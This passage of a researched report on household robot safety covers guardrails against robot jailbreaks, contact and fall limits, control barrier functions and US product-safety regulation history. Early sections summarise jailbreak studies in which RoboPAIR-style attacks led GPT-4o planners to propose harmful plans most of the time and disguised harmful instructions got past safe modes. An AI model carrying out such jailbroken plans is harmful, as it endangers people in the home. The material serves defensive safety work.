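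In *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (2025), Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues found a similar problem outside the home. They trained classifiers on general jailbreak examples and tested them on requests to a self-driving car, a ship and a four-legged robot. Using text alone, the classifiers were right 56%, 73% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simply adding images lowered the scores for the car and the ship to 52% and 53%, and hardly changed the score for the four-legged robot.

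The problem can be fixed, at least in those settings. Marchiori and colleagues trained a component to relate the words to the picture, and adjusted the general examples to resemble the robot's normal data. Average detection rose to nearly 99%, with a delay of about 0.08 seconds. One version of the classifier got every answer backwards. Reversing its output would have made it perfect, but a manufacturer without labelled attacks for testing would not have known to do that.

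Despite these findings, camera images can still help a household guardrail detect danger. Most of SafeAgentBench's unsafe tasks can be recognized as dangerous from the instruction alone, so the image adds little. But if someone asks a robot to put a pan on the floor where a baby is sitting, the guardrail can detect the baby only from the image. Wang and colleagues' comparison of six guardrails did not include HomeGuard, which is designed to find such risks in household scenes.

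### Why a guardrail's own results may not carry over

AgentSpec's developers reported no harm in ten categories of household hazard, but they had written its rules by hand from descriptions of those hazards. Their result shows that the rules work when their author knows the hazards in advance. Two other teams got much worse results. Wang and colleagues found that AgentSpec lowered the harm rate by about a quarter, from 47.74% to 35.55%. *RoboSafe* (2025), which used plain hazardous requests, reported a reduction of about a fifth, from 84% to 66%. RoboSafe's developers had an interest in a rival doing badly, but the October comparison supports their result.

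For each action, RoboSafe has a model write short checks on the current scene, such as whether there is a fork in the microwave. Other checks look back over recent actions, for example to make sure the robot turns off a stove it has turned on. RoboSafe's developers reported harm in 4.78% of hazardous tasks, close to the 5.75% in the October comparison. But they reported that the robot completed 89% of safe tasks and was only about 15% slower with RoboSafe, whereas in the October comparison it completed 11.33% of them and took more than four times as long as without a guardrail.

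The difference is hard to explain because both teams used SafeAgentBench's safe tasks, the same simulator and GPT-4o, although they used different planning software around GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues may also have connected RoboSafe incorrectly to their test framework, parts of which they wrote with an AI coding tool, though they checked the code. Someone would have to repeat the test to find out which figure is right.

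Changing the planner can also change how many attacks a guardrail misses. MADRA missed 23% of RoboPAIR attacks when the planner was GPT-4o, but 74% when it was DeepSeek. The wording that RoboPAIR found for DeepSeek was apparently also better at getting past MADRA. A robot maker that replaces its planner in a software update therefore can't assume that the guardrail still works.

The October attacks targeted the planner, not the guardrails, so the results probably overstate how well all six guardrails would withstand a determined attacker. RoboGuard's failure rate on the original 70 harmful requests rose from 5.7% to 10% when Taheri and colleagues let an attacker follow the guardrail's internal decisions.

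Researchers have tested few guardrails on physical robots. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists defences, such as PROTEA and LogicGuard, tested only in simulation. RoboSafe's physical test consisted of two tasks on a small arm. RoboGuard's was more thorough, but it used the Jackal, a robot that has no arms and can't spill, drop or cut anything.

All six guardrails in the comparison also rely on readable text, such as a request, a plan or a named action like "pick up mug". A vision-language-action model produces no written plan to check. If a robot uses one for chores, such a guardrail can check the request or a planner's instructions to the model, but not whether the model follows them safely.

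### A separate guardrail or a safer model?

Joonkyung Kim and colleagues argue for modular guardrails in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model. The alternative to modular guardrails is to train the planner itself to recognise and refuse dangerous actions.

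A robot company can add a modular guardrail to a planner that it bought and can't retrain, and it can correct a faulty rule without changing the planner. An outside tester can examine the guardrail separately. Wang, Zhao and Zhang add that the line between safe and unsafe depends so much on the situation that no training set could cover every case.

Training also needn't add any delay, and it may avoid some of the false alarms. In the MADRA experiments, GPT-4o with no added safety method rejected 70.1% of unsafe instructions and no safe ones. With the debate added, the robot rejected 96.8% of unsafe instructions, but also 15.3% of safe ones. The much smaller Llama-3-8B rejected only 25.3% of unsafe instructions by itself, so a better model can reject far more of them with hardly any false alarms.

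If the robot can carry out whatever gets past both defences, the two approaches reduce different parts of the same product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{planner proposes harm}) \times P(\text{guardrail misses it} \mid \text{planner proposes it})$$

Ravichandran and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest evidence on jailbreaks. GPT-4o's training made it refuse nearly all the harmful requests when they were worded plainly, but under RoboPAIR it proposed harmful plans 92.3% of the time. RoboGuard missed about 2.5% of those plans, so harmful plans got through in 2.3% of cases overall. The guardrail also used GPT-4o, so its model was no more capable than the planner's, and it did better because it never received the attacker's prompts.

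That protection doesn't help when the planner makes a mistake without being tricked. If GPT-4o as a planner fails to predict that a sealed can will explode on a burner, GPT-4o as a guardrail will probably miss it too. The guardrail would then need information that the planner lacks, from hand-written rules, different training or another sensor.

None of this shows how well a planner would do if its developers had trained it specifically on household hazards and attacks. The October comparison varied the guardrail but used only general-purpose planners. To separate the effects of such training from those of guardrails, researchers would need to test one planner with neither, with each alone, and with both, on the same attacks and everyday chores.

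## Can limits on force, speed and power make a robot safe whatever its model decides?

Limits on force, speed and power can keep a robot's touch fairly gentle whatever its model decides. They give much less protection against a two-legged robot falling over, and almost none against a robot handing somebody the wrong tablets. Engineers rely on such limits because a simple part with one function is much easier to check than a language model.

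### Protection the model can't change

The classical approach treats the model as untrusted. Designers assume that it may command any movement the motors can produce, and put the protection into simpler parts that it can't change. For example, a separate safety controller might measure each joint's speed and cut the motor's current if the speed exceeds a fixed limit. The model could request a faster movement but would have no command to raise the limit. Unitree's Go2 robot dog lacked this separation, since its language model could turn off obstacle avoidance.

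*Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment.

The standard IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that should "achieve or maintain a safe state" (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). Such a function fails dangerously if it can't act when someone needs it. A speed limiter that stops a factory arm for no reason has also failed, but usually not dangerously.

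Engineers grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and the machinery standard ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e. Industrial robots' most important safety functions typically have to reach performance level d or integrity level 2, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Both levels correspond to a rate between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. At those rates, 10,000 home robots each working eight hours a day would have between three and 29 such failures a year. A failure would hurt someone only if the robot needed the protection before anybody found the fault.

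The rate comes from data about components. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) works through the method for contactors, the heavy switches that cut power to the motors. Suppose that a tenth of such switches have failed dangerously after a million operations, and that a robot uses its switch 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. The average time to a dangerous failure is then

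$$\text{MTTF}_D = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.1 \times 7{,}300} \approx 1{,}370 \text{ years}$$

The engineer then considers whether a second switch can take over if the first fails, what share of dangerous failures the electronics would detect, and whether one event, such as overheating, could disable both switches. The study's reference design has two switches and detects at least 99% of dangerous failures.

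### Why a language model has no such failure rate

Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate as they would a switch's, by running a batch of copies until some break. For ordinary safety software, they instead use stricter development methods at higher integrity levels. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that strict methods are not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team could review every line of the training code without discovering that the robot will put a sealed can on a burner.

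The alternative is to measure how often the model fails, but a language model has no single failure rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that a failure rate under IEC 61508 applies to one specified safety function. For a language model, the rate could be per task, per conversation or per response, and someone also has to judge whether each response was a failure.

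The rate also depends on who is talking to the robot and how they word their requests, whereas a switch's reliability does not. In Huang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, disguising the harmful goals made harm about ten times as likely.

Even with a fixed group of users, testers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in a million hours. A thousand robots would have to run day and night for 125 days to reach that total, and the count would start again whenever the maker changed the model.

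### How hard a robot may touch someone

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, gives the best-known limits on contact. It sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that ISO moved these limits unchanged into the 2025 revision of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, but ISO wrote neither document for homes.

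The limits mark the point where pressure starts to hurt, well before it causes injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) cites early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that causes pain.

An engineer can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the person's tissue as a spring. The spring can store a certain amount of energy before its force reaches the limit, and the collision must not put in more than that. This gives

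$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the tissue, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the masses of the body part and the robot that take part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 estimates $m_R$ as half the robot's moving mass plus its load. For a 30 kg robot with empty hands, that is 15 kg.

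The table combines this value with the body data reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a litre of water.

| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Resulting speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |
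| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.18 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.27 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.28 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.15 m/s |

Contact that lasts less than half a second is usually allowed twice the force, which doubles the permitted speed. NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres a second would still exceed the limit in every row.

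This doesn't prove that NEO would hurt anyone it bumped into. The formula has no term for padding, which spreads and reduces the force, and a light forearm has less mass behind it than the whole robot. Prather and Keller warn that nobody yet knows what the contact limits for a humanoid should be, because the specification covers single arms on a stable base.

The formula can also allow too high a speed. If the robot traps someone's hand against a worktop, the hand can't move away, so the speed limit falls from 0.67 to 0.13 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating the limit separately for such cases, though ISO/TS 15066 doesn't require it.

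Sharp objects are a bigger problem, because the safe force shrinks with the area of contact. Behrens and colleagues propose a pressure limit of 50 newtons per square centimetre for squeezing the abdomen. A knife tip of one square millimetre would reach that pressure with only half a newton of force, about the weight of a small egg. Their limits don't apply to blades, but the arithmetic shows why a force limit set for an empty hand offers little protection once the robot picks up a knife.

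### Children and frail people

The pain limits come from tests on healthy adults. The pressure limits are based on a study of 100 of them, and many of the force limits for blunt contact are provisional values from older literature. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people of working age and excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications. Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), and Han, Park and colleagues tested 40 in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022). None of these studies provides a limit for a toddler or an 85-year-old with brittle bones.

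Crash tests provide some evidence about the risk to children. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot with a hard nylon bumper into a 15 kg child dummy. They estimated a 14% chance of serious head injury when the robot hit the head at 3.1 metres a second. When it hit the chest, the estimated chance of serious injury was 32% for a 60 kg robot and 51% for a 133 kg one.

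At 1.5 metres a second, the direct blow caused no sign of serious injury. The Head Injury Criterion was 44, far below the 500 that the researchers associate with a 5% chance of serious injury. 1X lists a value below 250 for NEO. But the researchers' simulation, which also covered milder injuries, predicted a 5% chance of skull fracture for children aged 3 to 12 at 1.41 metres a second, almost exactly NEO's walking speed, and concussion in the smallest children at 0.15 metres a second.

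A gentle push can also knock someone over. In half of the 14 trials with a child dummy, the fall to the concrete floor would have caused a serious head injury, and speed made little difference. Force limits can't prevent these injuries, because the floor causes them. Older people face a similar danger. The researchers estimate that people over 70 are also 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely to break a shin in a collision.

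In the simulation, lowering the robot's speed helped most, followed by using softer materials. Replacing hard plastic with rubber reduced the peak acceleration of a child's head by up to 82%. Making the robot lighter helped little unless it weighed less than about 20 kg. Until there are established limits for children and frail people, makers have good reason to set a home robot's speed well below what the limits for adults allow.

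### A fall releases more energy than a collision

Take a robot with NEO's listed weight and height, 30 kg and 1.68 metres. Walking at 1.4 metres a second, it carries a kinetic energy of

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 30 \times 1.4^2 \approx 29 \text{ joules}$$

If it topples, its centre of mass drops by half its height. Treating the robot as a rigid, uniform rod that pivots at the feet, the energy released is

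$$E = mg\frac{L}{2} = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.84 \approx 247 \text{ joules}$$

That is more than eight times the walking energy, and about as much as a 10 kg sack gains by falling 2.5 metres. The top of the rod, where the robot's head would be, reaches the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.68} \approx 7 \text{ metres a second}$$

A falling robot would hit a person in its path before it reached the floor. When the top of the rod is one metre above the floor, roughly head height for a three-year-old, it is moving at about 4.5 metres a second, well above the highest speed in the crash tests.

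A real robot can fall differently from a rigid rod because its knees may buckle, its feet may slip or its arms may hit a table first. Its weight may also be concentrated higher or lower than a uniform rod's. The calculation leaves out any resistance from the motors and any speed the robot had before it fell, so the true figures could be lower or higher.

Low weight reduces the energy of a fall but not the speed at which the head lands, because the formula for that speed doesn't contain the robot's mass. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 66 kg and 1.63 metres. Such a robot would release about 528 joules in a fall, but its head would land at nearly the same speed as NEO's.

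### When switching off makes the robot fall

An emergency stop usually cuts the power and applies the brakes, which suits a factory arm bolted to the floor. But a two-legged robot uses its motors to keep its balance, and Prather and Keller warn that it may topple even with every joint locked. If the stop button is on the robot's body, the robot could fall on the person who presses it.

The robot therefore needs a way to stop that still uses power. Prather and Keller outline a scale of responses to an emergency stop or fault. The lowest level cuts the power, and the next applies brakes. Above those, the robot curls up, or looks at its surroundings and moves into a safe position, perhaps with reserve power in its joints. At the highest level, it always moves so that it would collapse away from people if it suddenly lost power.

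Agility Robotics' warehouse humanoid, Digit 5, moves aside, stops or sits down when it detects a person nearby (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting down reduces the energy of any fall. If the 30 kg robot lowered its centre of mass to 40 centimetres, a fall would release about 118 joules instead of 247. But Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, and it could stay standing if the AI missed someone.

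A robot can also learn to fall with less force. In simulation, *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak force between robot and ground by 68.3%, mainly by having the robot pull in its legs and land on its lower body. *SafeFall* was designed to protect the robot's head and hands, and did not measure what would happen to someone underneath.

The evidence for soft covers has a similar gap. In Prather and Keller's survey, only 1X and Clone made humanoids without hard shells. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested protective covers on a real humanoid during falls, including falls caused by power loss. The covers reduced the median impact pressure from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals, but the aim was again to prevent damage to the robot.

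A robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it can stay upright with the power off. It still needs a low centre of gravity, and it can't climb stairs, which matters in many homes.

Keeping a robot away from people is harder at home than in a warehouse. As an illustration, Prather and Keller suggest a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. The robot would stand still when a person entered the zone. For NEO, the zone would be almost 3.4 metres across, wider than many kitchens.

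A controlled crouch is itself a safety function, so it needs evidence that it works. Prather and Keller argue that a failure rate per hour describes balance poorly, because a robot can fall on a loose rug without any part failing. They recommend measuring how often the robot keeps its balance in specified tasks and disturbances, but found no published standard tests for this. ISO has begun work on a safety standard for industrial robots that balance themselves.

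### Steering movements away from danger

Fixed limits slow the robot everywhere. A control barrier function lets it move quickly in open space and restricts it only near a hazard. Engineers choose a quantity $h$ that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Many times a second, the software allows only movements that satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is how fast $h$ is changing and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose a robot carrying a full kettle must stay at least half a metre from a child. Then $h$ is its distance from the child minus 0.5 metres. With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the gap may close at up to 1 metre a second when the child is 1.5 metres away, but only 0.2 when the child is 0.7 metres away. At half a metre it may not close at all. If the child runs towards the robot, the robot has to back away, which it can't do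 with a wall behind it.

The filter changes the model's proposed movement as little as possible and needs little computing time. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several such filters for vision-language-action models. Taheri and colleagues explain that one of them, VLSA, encloses the gripper and an obstacle in egg-like shapes and adjusts the movement only when they are about to collide. A robot's elbow can also hit a child, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) applies the idea to several parts of the arm.

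The mathematics guarantees safety only if the information about the scene is right. The filter in the kettle example needs the positions and speeds of the child and the kettle as inputs, along with the information that the kettle is hot. If an open fridge door hides the child from the camera, the filter calculates $h$ without the child and allows the movement.

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) used a learned filter to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. Without a filter, the arm always spilled them. With a cruder filter, it could lift the bag only slightly and barely move it along the table. The learned filter can address this kind of hazard because it uses a neural network to predict how the scene will change, but safety then depends again on a component with no known failure rate.

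### Harm without a hard touch

*Failing Gracefully* (2026) divides a household robot's hazards into its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object. When the robot carries a bowl of hot soup, the soup is the main danger. Force limits protect people from the robot's body, but only partly from the object.

Such harm has little to do with mechanical energy. A robot could, for example, pour a litre of boiling water over someone's arm without touching them. The water gives off about 260,000 joules of heat as it cools to body temperature, roughly a thousand times the energy of the falling robot.

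Limits on movement also left this gap in Huang and colleagues' tests, where the real arm carried out most of the disguised harmful instructions despite its safe mode.

Household objects can sometimes provide protection that the robot's own limits don't. The model can't change a valve or lock that has no connection to it, just as it can't change the robot's speed limiter.

| Harm | What the robot does | Protection outside the robot |
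|---|---|---|
| Scalding | Tilts a kettle slowly | A lid that limits how fast water can pour out |
| Gas leak | Turns a hob knob without lighting the gas | A valve that closes when there is no flame |
| Wrong medicine | Hands over a small bottle | A locked dispenser that releases only the prescribed dose |
| Someone trapped in a fire | Locks a door | A lock that always opens from the inside without a key |

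These devices also protect people from human mistakes, but a robot maker can't assume that every customer has them. The maker would have to require them, supply them with the robot, or remove the tasks that need them.

It is difficult to prevent a robot with general-purpose hands from doing a particular task. NEO's maker could forbid it to carry hot liquids and put a temperature sensor in each palm to enforce the rule. The sensors would detect a hot metal pan but not boiling water in an insulated jug. The rule would also stop the robot from bringing anyone a cup of tea.

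## How has product safety law dealt with household machines that can hurt people in many ways?

In the United States, companies can sell most household machines without government approval. The government can later impose a safety rule or seek a recall, but it has usually acted after people were hurt, and on one hazard at a time. This approach worked for garage doors that crushed children, because engineers could design a simple physical test for the danger. It is much less suited to a robot that cooks, carries and cleans.

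### What American law requires

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates products sold for use in and around the home, which would include a robot like NEO. The agency protects the public mainly after products go on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018).

The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) requires a maker to certify a product only if a safety rule applies to it. The maker can usually rely on its own tests, because the Act requires testing by outside laboratories mainly for children's products. A machine that does laundry is not a children's product, even if it is used in a home with children.

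The commission can issue a mandatory standard only if it is "reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury". The Act does not define an unreasonable risk. In a 1978 case about swimming-pool slides, *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC*, a federal appeals court compared the severity and likelihood of the injury with the burden that a rule would put on makers and consumers. Roughly, a rule passes if

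$$\text{injuries prevented} \times \text{harm per injury} > \text{cost of the rule}$$

Suppose 10,000 robots scald 146 people a year while making tea, and adding a $50 part to each robot would prevent half of those injuries. Over five years, the part would prevent 365 scalds at a cost of $500,000, or about $1,370 per scald. Most people would pay more than that to avoid a bad burn, so a rule requiring the part would probably pass. But the commission would need to know how often the robots scald people, which nobody can calculate yet.

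The commission must also rely on a voluntary standard, mostly written by industry, instead of issuing its own if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to follow it. To issue a rule, the commission must show that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. Anyone the rule harms can challenge it in a federal appeals court, which will uphold it only if substantial evidence supports the commission's findings. The rule covers only products made after it takes effect, so older machines can stay in people's homes.

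The commission depends heavily on companies to report problems with products already on sale. Section 2064 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires makers, distributors and retailers to inform it immediately if they have good reason to think a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* defines "immediately" as within 24 hours, although a company that is truly uncertain may spend a reasonable time investigating first.

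The commission can order a company to repair or replace a dangerous product or refund its price. The commission doesn't have to compare costs and benefits first, as it does for a new rule. But the company is normally entitled to a hearing, which takes time, so the commission negotiates most recalls instead. If the danger is imminent, the commission can go straight to court.

### One series of standards for many appliances

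The International Electrotechnical Commission covers household appliances in a series of standards called IEC 60335. Part 1 sets requirements for all of them, such as protection against electric shock, overheating and moving parts. More than a hundred Part 2 standards add to or change those requirements for particular appliances. The one for kettles, for example, covers what happens when somebody switches on an empty kettle.

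An appliance with several functions has to meet the Part 2 standard for each function, as far as is reasonable. A machine that both chops and cooks soup falls under Part 2-14, for kitchen machines, and Part 2-15, for appliances that heat liquids. The tester also has to consider how one function affects another. Chopping cold carrots and boiling water are each fairly easy to assess, but doing both in the same bowl adds a danger, because the blades can throw boiling soup against the lid.

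This method works only if the tester knows the functions in advance, because they determine which Part 2 standards apply. A list of functions also shows which combinations need checking. For $n$ functions, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A cooker with five functions has ten pairs of functions, which a laboratory could test. A robot that can do 100 chores has 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 if the order matters, as it did when the robot put a bottle of oil by a burner and later switched the burner on. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, since a general-purpose robot has no fixed list of chores.

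A robot can hurt people even when the objects it uses meet their own safety standards. A kettle can meet every requirement of Part 2-15 and still scald someone when a robot pours from it, because the standard assumes that a person is holding the handle. Part 1 also generally leaves out the risk of children playing with an appliance, which is a serious omission for a robot that children will treat as a playmate.

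### Garage doors and the children under them

An automatic garage door opener moves a heavy door on command, and the person using it may not be able to see who is in the way. Children used to press the wall switch and race out before the door came down. CPSC warned parents that some children had died even under doors that were supposed to reverse.

CPSC (1991) counted 46 confirmed deaths of children aged 2 to 14 involving automatic garage doors between March 1982 and December 1990. A voluntary standard from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety-testing organisation, already required doors to reverse, but it did not cover openers that people had installed years earlier. According to CPSC's *43 Children Die Parents Urged To Replace Unsafe Garage Door Openers*, some of those older openers stopped the door when it hit something but did not reverse it, which could leave a child pinned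 underneath.

The *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 1990* made UL's protections against entrapment mandatory for garage door openers. Openers made from January 1991 had to reverse a closing door within two seconds after it touched a two-inch block on the floor. CPSC's *Safety Commission Publishes Final Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers* (1992) lists the extra protections that makers could choose from for openers made from January 1993. They could add a sensor, either an electric eye across the doorway or a strip on the edge of the door, or use a wall button that someone had to hold down until the door had closed. If that person let go, the door went back up.

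Deaths from garage door entrapment fell sharply after the 1993 entrapment protection requirements appeared in UL's standard. In *Update of Automatic Garage Door and Garage Door Openers Entrapment Incidents*, a commission memo, Hooper (2003) reports 51 deaths of children under 15 between March 1982 and June 1992, about five a year, and four deaths in the five years from December 1996, fewer than one a year. In *Pilot Impact Assessment of the Inherent and External Entrapment Protection Requirements*, Kapp (2023) counted 63 fatal entrapments in the ten years before the requirements appeared and 20 in the ten years after.

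Kapp works for UL's standards organisation, which has an interest in the result, and the study did not rule out other causes, such as safety campaigns. It also couldn't establish how old the openers were. But Kapp thinks the number of openers in use was probably rising, which would normally have led to more deaths. The new protections are therefore the most likely reason for at least part of the fall in deaths.

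However, the two-inch block was a poor substitute for a child. *Automatic garage door openers* (1996), a study in the journal *Pediatrics*, tested 50 openers and found that 12% failed to reverse when the door hit a block of wood, while 40% failed when it hit a child-sized mannequin lying on its back. A soft chest probably gives way under the door, so the opener doesn't detect the obstacle in time.

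An electric eye can also fail to protect children if it is installed too high. Hooper describes two cases in which the eye was 21 inches above the floor instead of the recommended four to six, so a small child could lie under the beam without breaking it. One child died and another was injured.

Owners later began closing their garage doors remotely by phone, which Congress hadn't anticipated in the 1990 law. CPSC (2015) proposed adding requirements for this to the federal rule, following changes in UL's standard. According to DASMA (2020), the door makers' trade association, an alarm must sound and a light must flash for at least five seconds before the door moves. If an obstruction twice stops the door from closing, the system must ignore further remote commands. These requirements are a good precedent for a robot's remote-control feature because they protect people the operator can't see.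 But the standards committee had to consider only one new function, and it knew exactly what the door would do.

### Two rules about blades

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the blades of walk-behind lawn mowers injured about 77,000 Americans a year in the 1970s. Many people reached under a mower to clear wet grass while the blade was still turning. The commission's 1979 rule required the blade to stop within three seconds after the operator let go of a control on the handle.

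The mower industry challenged the rule in court. In *Southland Mower v. CPSC* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the three-second limit because the injury data supported it, but struck down a requirement that mowers be designed to keep feet out of the chute that throws out cut grass, because the commission had too little evidence of injuries there. The blade rule applied to mowers made after June 1982, almost nine years after the industry's trade association had asked for a federal standard. The bar that operators hold against the handle is still a familiar part of American mowers.

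The attempt to regulate table saws began similarly but failed. A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into the blade by hand. In 2003, people associated with SawStop, a company whose saws stop the blade when it touches skin, asked the commission to require this protection on all table saws.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) sets out the test that the commission wanted. A probe standing in for a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre a second, and the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. At that speed, the saw has about

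$$t = \frac{0.0035 \text{ m}}{1 \text{ m/s}} = 3.5 \text{ milliseconds}$$

to act, far less time than a person needs to react. A maker could stop the blade with a brake, as SawStop does. The woodworking company Felder instead uses magnets to push the blade below the table.

The commission had unusually good data on table-saw injuries. In 2017, hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 26,500 people for injuries from contact with the blades, including 2,800 with amputations. The voluntary standard had required an improved blade guard on new saws since 2010. A special study suggested that the guards might help, but injuries showed no decline up to 2021. The commission expected its own rule to prevent or reduce the severity of about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of at least $1.28 billion.

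Competition was a harder problem. SawStop held patents on its technology and had persuaded a trade tribunal in January 2017 to ban imports of a rival saw from Bosch. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned that the rule's costs would drive most or all small table saw manufacturers out of the market.

In September 2025, 22 years after the petition, the commission withdrew the proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Peter Feldman, its acting chairman, said in a CPSC statement that the commission would not spend resources on rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". A German company had bought SawStop in 2017. At the 2017 rate, about 60,000 people would have lost at least part of a finger while the commission considered the rule, although no rule would have prevented all of those injuries.

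Regulators did not adopt the table-saw rule, even though it had a clear test and injury data at least as good as those for mowers. A robot rule could face the same difficulty if one company patented the best way to stop a humanoid from falling on people.

### Acting without a new rule

The commission used the threat of recalls to make hoverboard companies follow a voluntary standard. Hoverboards are self-balancing, two-wheeled electric boards, and in late 2015 many of their lithium-ion batteries began to catch fire. In the eleven weeks up to 17 February 2016, the commission received reports from 24 states of 52 fires, which destroyed two homes.

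UL had just produced UL 2272, a set of electrical tests for hoverboards. On 18 February, the commission told makers, importers and retailers in a letter that it would treat boards that did not meet UL 2272 as an unreasonable fire risk, and that it could seize or recall them. In July, ten companies recalled about 501,000 boards.

The commission had a usable standard, UL 2272, within months instead of years because testers already knew how to make batteries fail. But it could do nothing about hoverboards whose owners ignored the recall, and in March 2017 a house fire in Pennsylvania that began with a charging hoverboard killed two girls. UL 2272 also did not address falls, so a board could pass every test and still throw its rider. A buyer who saw the certification mark might easily have thought it covered both fires and falls.

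Peloton did not cooperate in the case of its Tread+ treadmill, whose moving belt could pull children, pets and objects under the back of the machine. According to the commission's later settlement, Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018 but did not tell the commission until March 2021. By then it knew of more than 150 incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a child.

When the commission warned the public in April 2021, Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". In May, Peloton agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills. It offered refunds and sent out a software update that locked the treadmill after use and required a four-digit code to start it again. In January 2023, it agreed to pay a civil penalty of just over $19 million.

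Peloton's software lock could reach customers far faster than a new part, but it protected people only when the treadmill was off. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had already pointed out that one incident happened while a parent was running on the treadmill, so a lock could not remove the hazard. Peloton later developed a physical guard for the back of the treadmill. Robot makers will also be tempted to fix every danger with software, including dangers that require a hardware change, such as a different hand or a softer arm.

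### Cookers that do several jobs

Multi-function cookers are closer to home robots, because one machine does several jobs with heat, pressure or blades. In May 2025, SharkNinja recalled about 1.85 million Foodi cookers in the United States. The cookers can pressure-cook and air-fry, but users could open the pressure-cooking lid too early, letting the hot contents burst out. CPSC's *SharkNinja Recalls 1.8 Million Foodi Multi-Function Pressure Cookers Due to Burn Hazard* (2025) lists 106 reports of burns, including more than 50 of second- or third-degree burns to the face or body.

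The cookers had been on sale since January 2019, but the recall notice doesn't give the date of the first burn, so it's unclear whether SharkNinja could have acted sooner. The remedy was a free replacement lid. Until it arrived, owners had to stop using the pressure function but could keep air-frying.

The company received one burn report for about every 17,400 cookers sold. A laboratory testing a few dozen cookers could easily have missed a problem that rare, unless it had deliberately tried to open the lid under pressure. If 10,000 home robots were sold in their first year and produced burn reports at the same rate, the expected number would be about 0.6, so there would probably be no reports and the robots would appear safe.

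The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Thermomix in Australia Pty Limited* (2018) gives the fullest official account of a company delaying action on such a hazard. The Thermomix TM31 chopped, weighed and heated food, and its lid could lift and release scalding contents. The Australian distributor's service department recorded problems with the lid or seal on 527 machines and mostly responded by replacing the lid.

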